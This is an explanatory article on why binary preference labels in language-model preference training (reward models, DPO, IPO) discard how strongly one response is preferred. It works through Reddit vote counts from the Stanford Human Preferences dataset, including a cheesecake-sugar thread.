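# Why a binary preference label cannot show how strongly one response is preferred to another

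## How a comment thread becomes a set of binary labels

Language models first learn to write from very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further on human judgments, so that they favour the responses people like better. This second stage, preference training, usually uses a collection of pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses to it, and a binary preference label that records which response people preferred but not by how much. In some datasets, the label comes from one person who read both responses. In others, it goes to the response with more votes or the higher score. This second kind is a majority label, and it records only which of the two numbers was larger.

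Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, a paper on using vote counts in preference training, print a small example from Reddit. Someone had baked a cheesecake from a recipe that called for 347 grams of sugar, had used 190 grams, and had found the result delicious and very rich. Why do recipes contain so much sugar, the baker asked, and do any bakes really need the full amount? The paper shows four of the comments that came back:

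- **y1, 101 votes.** A cheesecake is full of rich ingredients (cream cheese, sour cream, eggs, butter) and the sugar balances them. The total looks large because it is for a whole ten-inch cake, of which one serving is about an eighth.
- **y2, 15 votes.** This commenter always halves the sugar, in order to taste everything else in the dessert.
- **y3, 14 votes.** This one almost always cuts it by a quarter to a half, for the flavour and because it leaves the teeth less gritty.
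- **y4, 9 votes.** A pastry chef in Brazil finds the local recipes too sweet and cuts the sugar at home, but makes things a little sweeter at work.

Only y1 really tries to explain why the sugar is there. The other three mostly report a habit, and y2 and y3 are nearly the same comment. Cho and colleagues suppose that a human judge would put y1 well ahead and rate the rest about equal. They ran no survey to check this, but it is hard to dispute that y2 and y3, at least, are about equal.

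Four comments make six possible pairs. Two of these pairs are enough to show that a binary label leaves out the size of the vote gap, which is large between y1 and y4 but only one vote between y2 and y3.

| Pair | Votes | Difference | Ratio | First comment's share | Binary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y4 | 101 to 9 | 92 | 11.2 | 0.918 | first preferred |
| y2 and y3 | 15 to 14 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.517 | first preferred |

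The difference is the vote margin, and the share is the first comment's votes divided by the votes of both. All three measures rank these two pairs in the same order, but the choice of measure matters because they can disagree on other pairs. For example, a pair at 1,005 to 1,000 has a bigger margin than y2 and y3 but a smaller ratio.

None of the three appears in the last column. It records only which of two numbers is larger, so 101 votes against 9 gets the same entry as 15 against 14. Cho and colleagues print a second thread, about why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body, with an even more lopsided vote. The top comment has 6,018 votes and the next has 21, and the entry for that pair is also "first preferred".

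### The dataset behind the thread

The baking thread comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which researchers at Stanford assembled from Reddit. Its documentation lists 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums. The baking forum supplies 47,647 of them, about an eighth. The researchers picked large forums where people post questions or instructions and where readers value helpful comments. They also wanted topics with some objective basis, so they included forums on engineering, physics and law.

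The votes that Cho and colleagues list are, strictly speaking, Reddit scores. In SHP, a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. A score of 101 therefore means that upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 100, which could be 100 upvotes and no downvotes, or 300 upvotes and 200 downvotes. The shares in the table are calculated from two such scores. The shares for y1 and y4, for example, don't come from asking 110 people to choose between them. Whether such scores measure strength of preference at all is a separate question.

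A pair enters the dataset only if the post is unedited text from before 2023 with a score of at least 10, and each comment has a score of at least 2. Stanford leaves out comments by moderators, deleted accounts and the post's author. It also collects at most 50 comments from any one post, which could still yield 1,225 pairs, because a few very large threads would otherwise dominate the dataset.

Early comments get more exposure, so they tend to collect higher scores whatever their quality. To account for this, Stanford also compares when the comments were posted, according to the card's introduction. If the higher-scoring comment was posted later, it overcame a disadvantage, and one can infer that readers preferred it. If it was posted first, its score might only reflect the extra exposure, so one cannot infer which comment readers preferred.

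Further down, though, the card's list of selection criteria states the rule backwards, requiring the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other. The rest of the documentation supports the version in the introduction. Every record in SHP has a field named seconds_difference, which Stanford defines as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came *after* the other, and which is never negative. A sample record in a copy of the card on DagsHub, a site that hosts data and code, fits this definition. The post in that record asks how to take raspberries apart into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme and has a score of 340. It appeared two seconds after the other, which is about how raspberry stains fade and has a score of 166. The line in the criteria looks like a mistake, and the working rule is that the preferred comment was not the earlier of the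 two.

Cho and colleagues give no times for the four comments in the baking thread, so we cannot tell which pairs satisfy the timing rule. If people posted the comments in the order y4, y3, y2, y1, all six pairs satisfy it, but if they posted them in the opposite order, each at a different moment, none does. The thread illustrates how scores become labels, but it does not show that SHP contains both pairs in the table.

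Each SHP record keeps both comments' scores, the ratio between them and the two posting times, next to a label that is 1 if comment A is preferred and 0 if comment B is. Stanford shuffled which comment counts as A so that about half the labels are 1. The information about scores is lost when someone trains a model on the label and ignores the other columns. Stanford suggests one way to use those columns, which is to train only on pairs whose score ratio exceeds some threshold, such as 2. With that threshold, y1 and y4 would stay in and y2 and y3 would drop out. But every pair that stays in still has the same kind of label, whether its ratio is 2.1 or 11.2.

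*WorldPM* (2025), a study of training preference models on public forums, builds its pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora in much the same way as SHP. For each post, the researchers drew two responses at random with different net votes and marked the one with more net votes as preferred. Under that description, a one-vote difference is enough to decide the label, although they also describe ways of sampling pairs that control for the margin.

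### What training does with a label

Developers commonly use such labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. This number, the reward, estimates how good the response is. Developers often build the reward model from the language model itself by adding a final layer that outputs a number instead of the next word.

Rewards are numbers and labels are verdicts, so something has to connect the two. The standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams and consumer products from the results of paired contests. For the first baking pair it reads:

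$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_4 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_4)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the post about the cheesecake), and $r(x, y_1)$ is the reward of comment $y_1$ as a response to that post. The left-hand side is the chance that a person shown both comments prefers $y_1$. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, to the reward gap, which is the reward of $y_1$ minus the reward of the other comment. The function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a chance of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the chance, because it depends only on the gap.

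The Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent both strong and weak preferences. Suppose the vote shares in the table were the probabilities of preferring the first comment. A share of 0.918 would then correspond to a reward gap of 2.42, and a share of 0.517 to a gap of 0.07, where each gap is the natural logarithm of the vote ratio. A reward model that matched these probabilities would separate y1 from y4 about 35 times as widely as y2 from y3.

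Training runs in the other direction. It starts from the labels and looks for rewards that would make them likely, and it does so by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the current rewards fit. For one labelled pair the loss is:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The winner, $y_w$, is the response with the label, and the loser, $y_l$, is the other one. The loss is 0.69 if their rewards are equal, 0.13 if the winner's is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. In the first baking pair, y1 is $y_w$ and y4 is $y_l$, and in the second, y2 is $y_w$ and y3 is $y_l$. In the formula, the label only determines which reward comes first in the subtraction.

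This loss assumes that the labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states in its review of the method. Majority labels do not meet this assumption. If we again take the shares at face value, y3 should beat y2 in about 48 draws out of 100, and y4 should beat y1 in about 8. But a majority label is not drawn at random, so repeating the count on the same scores always gives y2 the win over y3.

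Once a reward model exists, developers can use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards responses with high rewards. The reward model is only accurate on text resembling its training data, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reference model is the language model as it stood before preference training. A setting called β (beta) controls the size of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

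Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward function, there is an exact formula for the language model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty: take the probability that the reference model gives to each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. One can then solve that formula for the reward, which gives:

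$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The full solution has one more term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward of one response is subtracted from that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r$ the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that has become more likely since preference training began, and negative for one that has become less likely. DPO replaces $r$ with $\hat r$ in the loss for reward models and adjusts the language model directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same derivation.

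To see the role of β, suppose the implicit rewards of y1 and y4 must differ by 2.42 and the probability of y4 stays the same. With β at 0.5, the trained model has to become about 126 times as likely as the reference model to write y1. With β at 0.1, the value Cho and colleagues use in their experiments, the factor is about 32 billion. Small changes can produce a factor that large because the probability of a whole comment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Spread over a hundred tokens, a factor of 32 billion amounts to making each one about 1.27 times as likely.

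Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that DPO in its original form relies on binary preference data, although people sometimes find the preferred response only slightly better and sometimes much better. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for training language models, gives a recommended example of a DPO record with three fields: a prompt ("The sky is"), a chosen response ("blue") and a rejected one ("green"). In that format, the first baking pair becomes a record with the cheesecake post as the prompt, y1 as chosen and y4 as rejected. The second has the same prompt, with y2 as chosen and y3 as rejected. Neither record has a field for the votes.

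## Why pairwise training treats the two pairs alike

Suppose a reward model begins by giving all four baking comments the same reward. The reward gap is then 0 between y1 and y4 and between y2 and y3, so both pairs have a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

Training changes the rewards in small steps that lower the loss. The size of a step depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the gap changes. With Δ for the reward gap, it is:

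$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The minus sign means the loss falls as the gap widens. The size of the gradient is 1 minus the probability the model currently gives the winner. At a gap of 0, the size is 0.5, so the first step pushes y1 away from y4 as hard as it pushes y2 away from y3.

| Reward gap | Probability of the winner | Loss | Size of gradient |
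|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.517 | 0.659 | 0.483 |
| 2.42 | 0.918 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Gaps of 0.07 for y2 and y3 and 2.42 for y1 and y4 would match the two pairs' vote shares, but training would not stop at either. At 2.42, y1 and y4 still have a gradient of 0.082. At 0.07, y2 and y3 have a gradient of 0.483, nearly as large as at the start, so training would keep separating two comments that are almost the same.

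The gradient never reaches 0, however large the gap. A larger gap always lowers the loss, so neither pair has a finite best gap. In practice the gap stays finite because the gradient shrinks so quickly as the gap grows. If training could adjust the two rewards freely in very small steps, widening the gap from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as long as widening it from 0 to 5. The final gap depends on how long training runs and how large the steps are, and these are the same for both pairs.

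A real reward model cannot adjust each reward separately, because changing the network to raise one comment's reward also shifts the rewards of others. The gradient on the network's internal settings is the number in the table multiplied by a second factor, which depends on the wording of the two comments. Neither factor includes the votes on these comments. The two baking pairs can still end up with different gaps because their wording differs, and what the network learns from similar pairs elsewhere can partly make up for the missing votes.

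### Certain labels and infinite gaps

DPO starts from the same position. Before the first step, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward and every reward gap is 0.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows what DPO converges to when everyone prefers one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite reward gap, and the best language model for an infinite gap never writes the losing response. This is true for any β, because infinity divided by β is still infinity. So the penalty that should keep the trained model close to the reference model has no effect on what DPO converges to.

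Small samples can hide disagreement. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response and a developer asks three of them. The chance that all three choose that response is 0.8 cubed, or about 51%, and the data would then look unanimous. A majority label creates the same problem however many people vote, because a 15 to 14 split enters the loss in the same way as a unanimous vote.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest why separate reward models suffer less from this. Developers usually regularize them, for example with a penalty on large rewards, which keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Regularization gives each pair a finite best gap, but the gap is still the same for both pairs. If one adds 0.05 times the sum of the two squared rewards to the loss, the best gap is about 2.13 both for y1 and y4 and for y2 and y3.

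### IPO's single target

The same researchers proposed another loss, identity preference optimization or IPO, which has a finite optimum by design. It uses the log-probability-ratio gap of a pair:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

This is DPO's implicit reward gap without the factor of β in front. The IPO loss is the squared distance between $h$ and a target:

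$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The setting τ (tau) plays the same role as β in DPO. The 2 in the target comes from using each pair twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. The best value of $h$ is halfway between these two targets, at 1/(2τ).

IPO replaces the infinite gap with a fixed target that is the same for every pair. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5, so training aims to make the odds of writing the winner rather than the loser about 148 times what they were in the reference model. That might be reasonable for y1 against y4, but the target is the same for y2 against y3.

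Cho and colleagues write β where the original paper has τ, which is harmless, but their version of the formula can mislead. They give 1/(2β) as the target for a difference in $r$, but earlier in their paper $r$ already includes a factor of β. Taken literally, that would make the target for $h$ equal to 1/(2β²), which is 50 at β = 0.1. Neither the original formula nor the one in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) has the extra factor, so the correct target is 5, or an implicit reward gap of 0.5 in DPO's units.

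Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compare DPO and IPO in a simple case with only two possible responses. The reference model writes each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. DPO trains the model to always write the first response. IPO trains it to write that response 99.3% of the time if τ is 0.1, and 62% if τ is 1.

They also ran a small simulation with three responses, in which the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. Majority labels produce this pattern from any thread of three comments with different scores. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put essentially all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength τ they tried, while IPO kept the probabilities spread out when τ was large.

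A fixed target has another drawback, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives. The target is measured relative to the reference model, which may give the loser a much higher probability than the winner. If the loser is more than 148 times as likely as the winner under the reference model, then at τ = 0.1 the IPO loss can reach zero while the trained model still ranks the loser above the winner. This could easily happen with y1 and y2, because y1 is many times longer and so is probably far less likely under the reference model.

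### Six pairs from one thread

The analysis so far treats each pair separately, but the thread's four comments form six overlapping pairs. Cho and colleagues write that conventional training would teach a model to prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y4 "all with the same margins between them". A short calculation shows that they are nearly right. It is not from a published paper, but anyone can check it by hand.

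If each of the four comments has its own independent reward, starting at 0, each win pushes a comment's reward up by 0.5 and each loss pushes it down by 0.5. Comment y1 wins all three of its comparisons, y2 wins two and loses one, y3 wins one and loses two, and y4 loses all three. The first step therefore moves the four rewards in proportion to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

After this step, the gap between y1 and y4 is three times the gap between y2 and y3. The factor of three comes from rank rather than the strength of the vote, since y1 and y4 are three places apart and y2 and y3 are one. The gaps between neighbours are all equal, although their vote margins are 86, 1 and 5.

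Later steps change this only a little. Because the wins and losses are symmetrical, the gap between y1 and y2 (101 votes against 15) stays exactly equal to the gap between y3 and y4 (14 against 9) throughout training. The middle gap, between y2 and y3, becomes slightly narrower than the other two. With very small steps, it ends up about 0.29 narrower in any thread of four comments, whatever their votes.

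IPO also spaces the comments evenly by rank. Its six targets of 5 cannot all be met, because three neighbouring gaps of 5 add up to 15 between y1 and y4, not 5. The total loss is lowest when neighbours are 2.5 apart, which puts 7.5 between y1 and y4.

The thread about shower water, whose three comments have 6,018, 21 and 9 votes, is an even clearer case. By the same symmetry, the standard loss always makes the gap between the learned scores of the first two comments equal to the gap between those of the last two.

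The choice of pairs matters more than the votes do. Cho and colleagues used at most five pairs from any post, so this thread would lose one of its six pairs. If the missing pair is y2 and y3, the first step does not separate those two comments. If it is y1 and y4, the step is proportional to 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for y1 to y4, and the widest gap between neighbours is between y2 and y3, which differ by a single vote.

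### Individual votes

Pairwise training treats the two pairs alike if someone reduces each pair's votes to one label before training. Binary labels alone don't cause this, since each vote is also a binary label.

Suppose each vote entered training as its own comparison. For the first baking pair there would be 101 records with y1 as the winner and 9 with y4 as the winner. (This again takes the Reddit scores at face value.) With $v_1$ votes for the first comment and $v_2$ for the second, the total loss is:

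$$-v_1 \log \sigma(\Delta) - v_2 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The first term falls as the gap widens and the second one rises. They balance where $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the first comment's share of the votes, which happens at:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}$$

The best gap is therefore 2.42 for the pair with 101 votes to 9, but only 0.069 for the pair with 15 to 14. It is finite as long as each comment has at least one vote. Minimizing the ordinary loss gives these gaps without any change to its formula.

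The difference appears from the first step. The table repeats the six-pair calculation with each pair's votes split by its shares and all pairs weighted equally.

| Comment | Votes | First step, majority labels | First step, individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 101 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| y2 | 15 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| y3 | 14 | −0.5 | −0.29 |
| y4 | 9 | −1.5 | −0.65 |

Training on individual votes moves the reward of y1 well above the rest and keeps the rewards of y2 and y3 close together. It lowers the reward of y2, because y2's wide defeat by y1 outweighs its two narrow wins. Training on majority labels raises the reward of y2, because every win counts equally, whatever its margin.

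If training continues, the gaps between neighbours settle at 1.91, 0.07 and 0.44. They add up to 2.42, the best gap for y1 and y4, so the six best gaps are all compatible, unlike IPO's targets. This follows from an older form of the Bradley–Terry model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes alongside the form with rewards. In the older form, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. The shares have exactly this form, with votes in place of strengths.

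One doesn't need to put every vote into training to get this benefit. Suppose a developer draws one vote at random each time a pair comes up. With $p$ for the first comment's share, the average push on the gap is:

$$p\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = p - \sigma(\Delta)$$

When the label is the share, the push at a gap of 0 is 0.418 for y1 and y4 and 0.017 for y2 and y3, and it reaches zero when the model's probability matches the share. With a majority label, the push is $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.5 for both pairs at a gap of 0 and never reaches zero.

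This works only on average. If the developer draws one vote and reuses it every time, that pair again has no finite best gap, and the label for the first pair would favour y4 about one time in twelve. These errors cancel only when the model learns from many similar pairs at once. Drawing a new vote each time the pair is used avoids the problem, as does using a soft label equal to the vote share.

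In IPO's original derivation, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also treat a recorded preference as the answer of one randomly chosen person. If the label is such an answer and each pair is fitted independently, the best value of $h$ is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. At τ = 0.1, this is 4.18 for the first baking pair and 0.17 for the second. Both values become 5 when a majority label replaces the random answer.

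*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies a related problem and compares a classifier fitted to all the individual labels with one fitted only to the majority labels. In the paper's basic model, $m$ people label each example independently. The probability that a person gives a particular label is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the example's features, with the same weights for everyone.

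If the features follow a Gaussian distribution and the logistic assumption is correct, then with enough examples the first classifier recovers the true weights. The second gets their proportions right but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of $m$, because a majority is more reliable than one person. If each of five people has a 60% chance of choosing the better response, their majority chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, the majority chooses it 99.1% of the time. The corresponding reward gaps rise from 0.41 to 0.77 and from 2.20 to 4.75, so both roughly double.

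Majority labels do better here than in the thread calculation because they preserve the relative size of the gaps. They can do so because the classifier pools many examples with similar features. When the preference is close, the majority favors one side in some examples and the other side in others, and this variation shows that it was close. If each comment has its own free reward, there are no similar examples to pool. The result also assumes that every example has the same number of labels, but the two baking pairs have 110 and 29 votes.

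When the logistic assumption is right, the variance of the estimated direction (the proportions among the weights) falls roughly as 1/m with all labels but only as 1/√m with majority labels. Majority labels have an advantage in this analysis when the assumption is wrong, for instance because some people are less reliable than others. Extra labels on each example then stop helping the classifier trained on all labels, while the one trained on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two real datasets and a large semi-synthetic one, where the classifiers that used majority labels gave badly calibrated probabilities and made more classification errors.

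When a reward model is trained on individual votes, the reward gap that minimizes the loss reflects how the annotators split, but a large language model may not learn that gap. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on every annotator's label as a separate record. Even the models trained on all the labels gave similar reward gaps to pairs that divided the annotators and pairs with high agreement.

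### What comparisons can determine

These calculations all concern how a particular loss uses the data. A broader question is whether any method could recover reward gaps from an unlimited number of comparisons. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a certain kind would determine it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) answered this for several kinds of data, including comparisons with and without errors, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The judge compares sequences of actions, and the reward of each sequence is a discounted sum over its steps. A judge who makes no errors always picks the sequence with the higher total, while one who makes errors picks it with a probability that rises with the difference in totals, following the Bradley–Terry formula.

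Error-free comparisons show only an order. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes that order. In some environments, neither does any other transformation that preserves the ranking of rewards and keeps zero at zero. For example, if four comments have one reward each, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 produce the same six pairwise labels as rewards of 100, 2, 1.9 and 0.

Comparisons with errors reveal more about the strength of a preference than error-free ones, because a judge who makes mistakes makes more of them on close pairs. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how close a pair is. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between all possible sequences and parts of sequences, the choice frequencies determine the reward of every step that can actually occur. They warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited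 data. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of a reward.

Their result helps explain what a majority vote does to preference data. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response. If an error is an answer that goes against the majority, individual answers would have a 40% error rate, and that rate determines the size of the gap between the responses. The majority of a very large sample would almost never be wrong. A developer who keeps only the majority answer therefore removes nearly all the errors, and with them the information about the size of the gap.

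According to Fang and colleagues, reward gaps among a fixed set of items can be identified under the Bradley–Terry model only if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. When they do, choice frequencies determine every reward up to a constant added to all of them, and so determine every gap.

Ford proved in 1957 that fitting the model to actual results requires a stronger condition. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other. Otherwise, no finite set of rewards fits best. For example, an item that won all its comparisons gets an infinite reward.

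Majority labels from a single thread cannot meet Ford's condition because they follow the order of the scores, so the comment with the top score (y1 in the baking thread) never loses. The individual votes meet it, since even y4 received nine votes to y1's 101. Fang and colleagues mention regularization as a way to guarantee a finite fit, but the gap can still be the same for every pair, as in the earlier example with squared rewards.

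These results don't carry over directly to a reward model that reads text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory deals with separate items, whereas a reward model uses one network to score every combination of prompt and response. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that the classical results are still a useful guide, and that learned rewards are only comparable between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. SHP never compares a comment about cheesecake with one about showers. Its labels can provide some information about gaps within each thread, but any difference in reward between the threads comes from how the network generalizes.

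Identifying a gap also depends on everyone having the same one. Suppose half the voters are indifferent between two responses, with a gap of 0, and the other half have a gap of 4.6, so they choose the first 99% of the time. The first response wins 74.5% of the votes, and the average gap is 2.3. A population in which everyone had a gap of 1.07 would produce the same 74.5%. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with as few as two annotators and two responses, no algorithm can recover the average reward for every possible population, even from unlimited comparisons.

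According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the standard fit matches the observed choice frequencies. The paper says that when people differ and the data are Gaussian, this produces a weighted average of their preferences that gives less weight to people with strong preferences. This is because, as in the example above, someone who already chooses a response 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often, so a stronger preference barely changes the frequency.

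Finally, votes may depend on more than the quality of the responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes people who don't always look closely and fall back on a default, such as picking whatever comes first. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap multiplied by a number for attention, plus a number for the default. The log-odds for y1 over y4 are 2.42. With no default, the reward gap would be 2.42 under full attention and 4.84 under half attention. A strong enough habit of voting for the top comment could also produce these log-odds with no reward gap. All three explanations fit the votes perfectly, and more votes of the same kind would not show which is true.

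## Where the size of a preference affects the trained model

A reward model can get the size of every gap wrong and still pick the best response in best-of-N sampling, a common method in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With the four baking comments as candidates, rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would select y1, and so would rewards of 100, 2, 1.9 and 0.

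*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues more generally that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to find good ones. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward preserves that order, even though it changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If only the order matters, the Bradley–Terry loss is optional. The paper replaces it with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. In tests on two datasets with six open language models, the classifiers were generally better than Bradley–Terry models at picking the best of 500 responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Existing reward models, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the final responses.

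The argument assumes that every response has one fixed true reward, and that annotators are right more often when the rewards of the two responses are far apart. It also assumes that the rewards are needed only to find the top response. The paper gives sampling-based methods as one setting where finding the top response is enough, and all its tests use best-of-N.

Even in this setting, knowing how strong preferences are can help a model learn the order of responses. *ResponseRank* gives an example with three responses. If people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, then B should be better than C, even if nobody compared those two.

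### How the penalty turns gaps into odds

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model does more than pick the top response. For a given prompt, it looks for the language model that maximizes:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

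The solution is the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Dividing one probability by another cancels the rescaling:

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_4)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_4)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_4))/\beta}$$

A reward gap therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$.

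The two sets of rewards that gave the same result with best-of-N now lead to different models. If β is 1 and the reference model writes each of the four comments equally often, the trained model writes y1 with a probability of 64% under rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and almost 100% under rewards of 100, 2, 1.9 and 0.

When a gap is the logarithm of a vote ratio, training multiplies the odds by that ratio raised to the power 1/β.

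| Pair | Votes | Vote-implied gap, β = 1 | Vote-implied gap, β = 0.1 | IPO target, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y4 | 101 to 9 | 11.2 | 32 billion | 148 |
| y2 and y3 | 15 to 14 | 1.07 | 2.0 | 148 |

The difference between 32 billion and 148 has little effect on what the model writes. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, the model writes the winner, y1, 99.3% of the time with IPO's target and would write it practically always with the vote-implied gap. If the vote-implied gap is the correct reward, IPO's target still achieves about 99% of the possible improvement in reward minus penalty.

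The harm is much greater for the close pair. Under the same assumptions, the best model writes y2 67% of the time, while IPO's target raises this to 99.3%. The increase adds about 0.02 to the average reward and 0.06 to the penalty. Reward minus penalty is then lower than if the model had not been trained on the pair.

The figure of 32 billion is still a reason not to take vote ratios literally as rewards. At β = 0.1, training raises the ratio to the tenth power, so one more vote for y4 would reduce the factor from 32 billion to 11 billion. For the top two comments in the shower thread, which have 6,018 votes and 21, the factor would be about 4 × 10²⁴. It is hard to see why a model's behaviour should be that sensitive to Reddit scores.

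A developer can choose a larger β or shrink all the rewards, which has the same effect on the odds. With β at about 0.48, the factor for y1 and y4 falls to 148, and the factor for y2 and y3 falls to 1.15. No choice of β makes the two factors equal, because one gap remains 35 times the other. The votes might therefore provide useful information about the relative size of the two gaps, even if their absolute size is arbitrary.

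### Weighing one gain against another

The size of a preference also matters when a choice involves risk. *ResponseRank* opens with a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. For a language model, the choice could be between a specific answer that might be wrong and a vague one that is safe.

Suppose the specific answer is good 80% of the time and wrong otherwise. If a good answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0, the specific answer has an average reward of 0.8. The model should therefore give the specific answer if the safe answer has a reward of 0.5, but the safe answer if its reward is 0.9. In both cases, people would rank a good specific answer first, the safe answer second, and a wrong specific answer last.

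Majority labels on all three pairs would not distinguish these cases. If each outcome has its own free reward, the standard loss spaces the three rewards evenly, for the same reason it did so with the comments in the shower thread. This would put the safe answer halfway between the other two, and the model would take the risk whenever the chance of a good answer was above 50%. If the safe answer is really worth 0.9, the model should take the risk only when that chance is above 90%.

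The same problem arises when a developer adds two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The table gives the reward gaps for two questions, each with a direct answer and a cautious one. Each gap is the direct answer's reward minus the cautious answer's.

| Question | Helpfulness gap | Safety gap | Sum | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −5 | −4 | cautious |
| Second | +5 | −1 | +4 | direct |

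The binary labels for the two questions are identical, since the direct answer is more helpful and the cautious answer is safer in both cases. Suppose the helpfulness model learns a gap of +2 for both questions and the safety model learns a gap of −3. The gaps sum to −1, so the cautious answer scores higher on both questions. Giving helpfulness more weight can make the direct answer score higher on both, but no pair of weights gets both questions right.

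Two separately trained reward models may differ in scale, a simpler problem that weights can fix. The standard loss keeps widening the gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses as training continues, so a model trained for longer can end up with larger rewards and dominate the sum. A developer who notices this can give that model a smaller weight.

In a third case, the model can't order every pair correctly. Suppose a reward model has only one adjustable number, $t$, and gives both y1 over y4 and y3 over y2 a lead of $t$, perhaps because it relies on a feature that y1 and y3 share. No value of $t$ orders both pairs correctly.

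With majority labels, the two pairs push $t$ equally in opposite directions, so the best $t$ is 0 and the model favors neither response in either pair. With vote shares as soft labels, the best $t$ is 0.85, so the model gets the lopsided pair right and the nearly tied pair wrong. If the data contained two pairs like y2 and y3 for every pair like y1 and y4, majority labels would give a best $t$ of −0.69, which ranks y4 above y1. Vote shares would give 0.52 and keep y1 ahead.

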